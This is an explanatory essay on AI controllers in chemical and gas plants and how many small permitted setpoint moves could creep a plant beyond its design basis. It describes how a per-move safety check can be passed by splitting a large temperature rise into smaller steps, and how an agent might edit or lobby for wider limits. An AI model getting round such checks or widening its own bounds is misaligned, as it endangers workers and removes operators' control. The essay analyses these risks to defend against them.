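Fixed baselines and budgets matter more when software moves the settings, because it can make thousands of small changes without anyone's help. An AI controller chooses its moves with a learned model. Some use a language model, and others use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Such a controller could take a plant outside its design basis without breaking a rule if five things were true:

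1. The controller may move settings repeatedly without fresh approval.
2. Its bounds are relative to the present value, or it can edit them.
3. Its moves mostly go in the same direction.
4. Nobody compares the total change with the design basis.
5. No independent protection stops the plant before the harm is done.

These premises describe a particular plant, not AI in general. If each held independently at half of all plants, all five would hold at about 3%. The real share could be higher, because staff who set loose bounds may also be careless about the baseline.

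### Repeated moves on real plants

AI controllers already act on real plants without approval for each move. In 2018 Google gave an AI system direct control of the cooling in some of its data centres, after the system had spent about two years only advising operators. In early 2022 the Japanese automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR used reinforcement learning to run part of a distillation column for 35 days. The software controlled two valves, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a news summary written by AI. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reported that staff had previously worked the valves by hand because existing control methods could not do the job.

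The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the software in 2023. By then it had controlled the column for almost a year, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Yokogawa's AI Is adopted at ENEOS Materials chemical plant*. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the companies trained the software on a simulator, engineers checked its actions, and operators reviewed its recommendations before it acted alone. The engineers sent it back for more training if they could not explain its behaviour.

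More recent projects give AI larger jobs. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents now directly control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Honeywell introduced a product to run control rooms autonomously for the petrochemical company Borouge International. In November 2026 Yokogawa made AI control a standard function of CENTUM, its main control system. More than 30,000 CENTUM systems have been deployed since 1975, according to Le Fil IA, but that figure doesn't show how many plants will use the new function.

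PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) describes refinery agents that generate new setpoints every few minutes. A controller that changes a setpoint every five minutes makes about 105,000 changes a year.

Such plants are still unusual. Krans and Idzikowski (2026), in *Agentic AI in OT*, write that most industrial AI agents only monitor equipment and notify staff, who then decide what to do. The risk of creep also depends on what the controller adjusts. Software that adjusts a valve to hold a level acts as an ordinary control loop, and the target stays where engineers set it even as the valve moves. Creep can happen much more easily when controllers choose the setpoints themselves, as in the refinery example.

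### Whether the bounds hold

Companies that sell AI controllers usually say they work within limits set by people. Imubit, which supplies refineries, says its controller runs "inside limits set by plant engineers". Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* quotes a similar phrase, "within defined boundaries". Neither phrase makes clear whether the limits are fixed values or, like a step limit, depend on the present setting. Yokogawa's announcement about Fadhili gives no numerical limits on the agents' moves.

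The evidence is clearer for the two test plants described earlier, the simulated acetone plant and the Korean air-handling trial. The agents in both had fixed ranges that they could not edit, so the premise was false there.

Krans and Idzikowski expect that AI agents will eventually rewrite control logic in real time without human involvement. If the plant's range limits are part of that logic, an agent could widen them. The obvious remedy is to keep the limits in a separate system that the agent can't write to.

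An agent could also get its limits widened by asking engineers. If it recommended a slightly higher maximum temperature every few months, they might approve each request, as they might for a colleague.

### Whether the moves go one way

The refinery agents described in PTQ learn to maximise an economic objective, such as profit margin, while staying within safety and equipment constraints. Like the optimiser in the earlier $500-a-day example, such an agent will keep raising the reactor temperature if a hotter reactor always earns more, but not if the best temperature varies with the weather or the feed.

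In one of the simulated plant's fault scenarios, repeated moves that appeared cautious did harm. A valve that vents hydrogen from the reactor had lost most of its capacity, and a language-model agent responded by repeatedly reducing production and changing the pressure setpoint. Vyas and Mercangöz found that these moves upset the balance between the reactor and the distillation column, and the reflux drum ran low. The plant stopped after about 237 minutes, by which time the original fault had gone.

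In early results from Fadhili, Yokogawa reports that the plant uses 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gas, and that the process is more stable. The agents may simply have stopped wasting steam and amine, or they may also have reduced the reserve that the plant would need if the gas became more acidic. The announcement does not show which.

Steadier control can justify running closer to a limit. Suppose a reactor's temperature has a standard deviation of 2 K, and engineers keep its average three standard deviations below a limit of 340 K, at 334 K. If an AI controller halves the standard deviation to 1 K, the average can rise to 337 K and the temperature will still exceed the limit only 0.13% of the time.

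That extra 3 K depends on the AI controller continuing to work. If it fails and operators take over with the old scatter of 2 K, a reactor left at 337 K will exceed the limit 6.7% of the time, about 50 times as often as before. Switching off the AI should therefore also return the setpoint to 334 K.

### What checks on single moves can catch

Vyas and Mercangöz tested several ways of checking an agent's commands before the simulated plant carried them out. They wrote 20 fault scenarios, with failed pumps, leaks, faulty sensors and combinations of these. With no agent, 18 of the 20 ended in a plant stop. They then ran four language models with each of five kinds of check:

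- "None" only confirmed that a command had the right format and was within its permitted range.
- "Judge" asked the same language model, in a second call, whether to accept the command.
- "Simulation" ran a copy of the plant 30 minutes ahead to predict what the command would do.
- "Rules" used ordinary code to check that the agent had cited real evidence, named the hazard, had the authority to act and followed the procedure.
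- "Rules and simulation" added a 30-minute prediction to those rules.

The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios.

| Model | None | Judge | Simulation | Rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Agents using any of the first three models had between five and eight stops with a check and seven without one. Both results are far fewer than 18, so most of the improvement came from having an agent at all. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could be chance.

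The checks had a much larger effect on Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. The rules cut its stops from 13 to 7, while the language-model judge raised them to 15. A judge that uses the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes, and can reject commands that would have helped.

In four scenarios a single pump failed. The agent did nothing without the rules, but with them it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Rules that only accept or reject commands can't start a pump, so blocking bad commands does not fully explain the improvement. The structured form that the agent had to fill in, or the feedback it received, probably helped it find the right command.

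In a separate set of runs, GPT-5 nano could make a new decision every five minutes for as long as a fault lasted. It had nine stops without a check, 11 with the judge, and five each with the simulation and the rules. This suggests that checking is more useful when an agent acts repeatedly, although Vyas and Mercangöz also had the agent diagnose faults differently in the two sets of runs.

None of these results covers months of drift, because the scenarios lasted between two and about four and a half hours of plant time and the agents acted only after something had gone wrong. Testing how they respond to a slow rise in temperature during normal operation would have required a different experiment.

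The most elaborate check, "rules and simulation", would also have trouble detecting creep. It rejects a command if the plant's smallest margin would fall more than 0.2 below its value with no action. A margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the trip. But "no action" means keeping the present settings, so each accepted move becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison.

Suppose the agent wants to raise the simulated reactor from 335.74 K to 340 K, and temperature has the smallest margin. A single move would reduce the margin by 0.35, and the check would reject it. If the agent went to 338 K and later to 340 K, the margin would fall by 0.18 and then 0.16, and both moves would pass. A half-degree move would reduce it by only 0.04.

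This would be easy to fix, because the software already measures the margin from the normal value. If it refused any move that left a margin below 0.8, all earlier moves would count toward the limit, and the temperature would stop at about 338 K. The simulated plant also has a fault monitor with a fixed baseline from 3,040 samples of normal operation, so in principle it could flag a plant that had moved far from those conditions.

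### Harms that a separate trip may miss

The strongest objection to the whole argument is that a separate safety system can override the controller. Its trips use their own sensors and act at fixed values, whatever the controller has requested. In the simulated plant, the protective logic overrides the agents' commands. When the agent's repeated moves drained the reflux drum, a trip on low drum level stopped the plant, an expensive but safe failure.

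An independent trip therefore prevents any harm that requires temperature, pressure or level to pass the trip value first, provided the equipment it acts on works. In the scenario with the damaged hydrogen valve, a pressure trip could have signalled the valve to open fully without producing the full flow. Yokogawa connected the Fadhili agents to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions, but does not describe the trips.

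Some harm builds up while every measured value stays on the safe side of its trip:

| Harm | What builds up | Why a trip may not act |
|---|---|---|
| Corrosion | Loss of metal | The pipe thins at temperatures well below the trip |
| Fatigue | Damage from repeated heating or pressure changes | Each cycle stays within its limits |
| Fouling | Deposits on heat-transfer surfaces | The control loop compensates, so the controlled temperature looks normal |
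| Unanalysed combinations | Several settings near the ends of their ranges | Each trip watches one variable |

Corrosion burst a pipe at Chevron's Richmond refinery without any trip value being reached, although people rather than an AI made the changes there. Suppose a pipe can safely lose 3 mm of metal and corrodes at 0.1 mm a year, so it should last 30 years. If a controller raises the temperature enough to double that rate, the pipe will last 15 years, and an inspection planned for year 20 will come too late.

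Fatigue depends on how often a controller moves a setting as well as how far. Suppose engineers designed a thick-walled vessel for one large temperature cycle a day over 20 years, or 7,300 cycles. A controller that put it through one such cycle an hour would reach that total in about ten months, even if it always returned the vessel to its original temperature. Smaller cycles do much less damage, so a controller that makes many tiny moves may cause no fatigue damage.

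When permitted changes combine, a trip may act at the right value and still not be enough. If an exothermic reactor's feed has become 10% more concentrated, the reaction may release about 10% more heat at the trip temperature. Emergency cooling with only 5% spare capacity would be too weak, even though the trip temperature had never changed.

These harms usually develop slowly, so inspectors have time to find them if they know conditions have changed. A controller can also take some of them into account. PTQ's *Refining India March 2026 Issue* (2026) describes AI that learns setpoints for crude oil units by balancing yield, energy and corrosion risk. But if the extra yield is worth more than the cost the software assigns to corrosion, the software will allow the corrosion unless there is a separate limit on total metal loss.

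### An AI controller and a human crew

Human crews can creep in all the same ways, as the operators at Texas City did when they routinely overfilled the tower, but an AI controller can do it faster. A crew that raises a setpoint by 0.5 K each eight-hour shift takes two days to move it 3 K, while a controller that makes the same change every five minutes takes half an hour. An engineer who reviews the settings once a day would find the crew's setpoint 1.5 K higher, but would find the controller's already at its range limit. If the controller had a step limit but no range limit, its setpoint could be far higher still.

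An AI controller may also be more persistent than human operators, because it pursues the same objective on every shift. When crews change, the next one may prefer a cooler reactor, so some of their adjustments cancel out.

Software can store the original setting exactly and restore it, whereas people retire or remember it wrongly. The plant has to arrange for this, because the controller may not look back that far by itself. The refinery agents in PTQ use a model trained on years of plant data, but the recent history used for each prediction covers only one to two hours. A setpoint that creeps by half a degree a day moves about 0.04 K in two hours, so almost no change would appear in that history.

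Giving an agent access to old records may not be enough either. Besides their live trial, Joo and Kim asked four language models to diagnose past incidents at the air-handling plant and gave them a tool to search its operating journal. The models used the tool in only 4 of 80 trials, and two of them never used it. They did use the relevant journal entry when the researchers put it in the prompt. A plant should therefore give the agent the original setpoint with every decision, and have separate software enforce the limit on total change.

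Replacing people can also remove a safeguard, because an experienced operator may notice an odd smell or remember that the reactor used to run cooler. Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, collected 247 examples of industrial AI, some in process control. The risks they identified include over-reliance on AI and the loss of workers' skills. Most of the examples came from an anonymous survey distributed mainly through LinkedIn, so the collection can't show how common either problem is.

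### Official guidance on AI in control systems

The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, from the US and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The advice is voluntary.

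The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment, because the models can be unreliable and invent facts. They also advise plants to limit AI's active control without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Plants should log the AI's decisions under its own identity and be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control.

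Several of these measures would help against creep. CISA advises plants to maintain a "known good state", which could serve as the fixed baseline for setpoints. It also suggests putting an AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing change management process. However, the guidance does not cap total movement.

Other parts of the advice could weaken a baseline if a plant applied them carelessly. CISA recommends continually updating AI models with new plant data, which keeps them accurate as the plant changes. But a model retrained on data from a reactor that has crept from 350 to 355 K may classify 355 K as normal. The agencies also expect mature plants to rely less on fixed setpoint thresholds and more on software that detects anomalies. Such software needs at least one reference that retraining does not change.

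British law treats AI like any other way of running a plant. HSE, the national workplace safety regulator, requires employers to assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety, and to reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. An employer could meet that duty with a cumulative limit, but the law does not prescribe one. HSE plans to publish new guidance on AI in 2026/27.

Chambers (2025), a scientist at the regulator, has proposed adapting established methods such as HAZOP to AI systems, though this is not official policy. For creep, a HAZOP team could add "many small moves in one direction" to the deviations it considers. More generally, the US NSA and its partner agencies advise deploying AI agents gradually, monitoring them closely and keeping them under human oversight.

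### The accident record

Neither these accounts of deployed AI controllers nor the guidance from CISA or HSE describes an accident in which permitted steps took a plant outside its design basis. The closest cases are simulated, such as the one in which the plant stopped after repeated cuts in production.

This is weak evidence that such accidents don't happen. Most of the accounts come from vendors and the trade press, which have little reason to look for slow damage, and few plants have used these controllers for long. If ten plants had each run one for three years without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as one accident per ten plant-years, by the rule of three.

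An accident of this kind might also be hard to recognise. Investigators who found a corroded pipe would record corrosion as the cause, and might not ask which software had raised the temperature over the previous two years. To find out, they would need the original setpoint and a dated log of every change to it.
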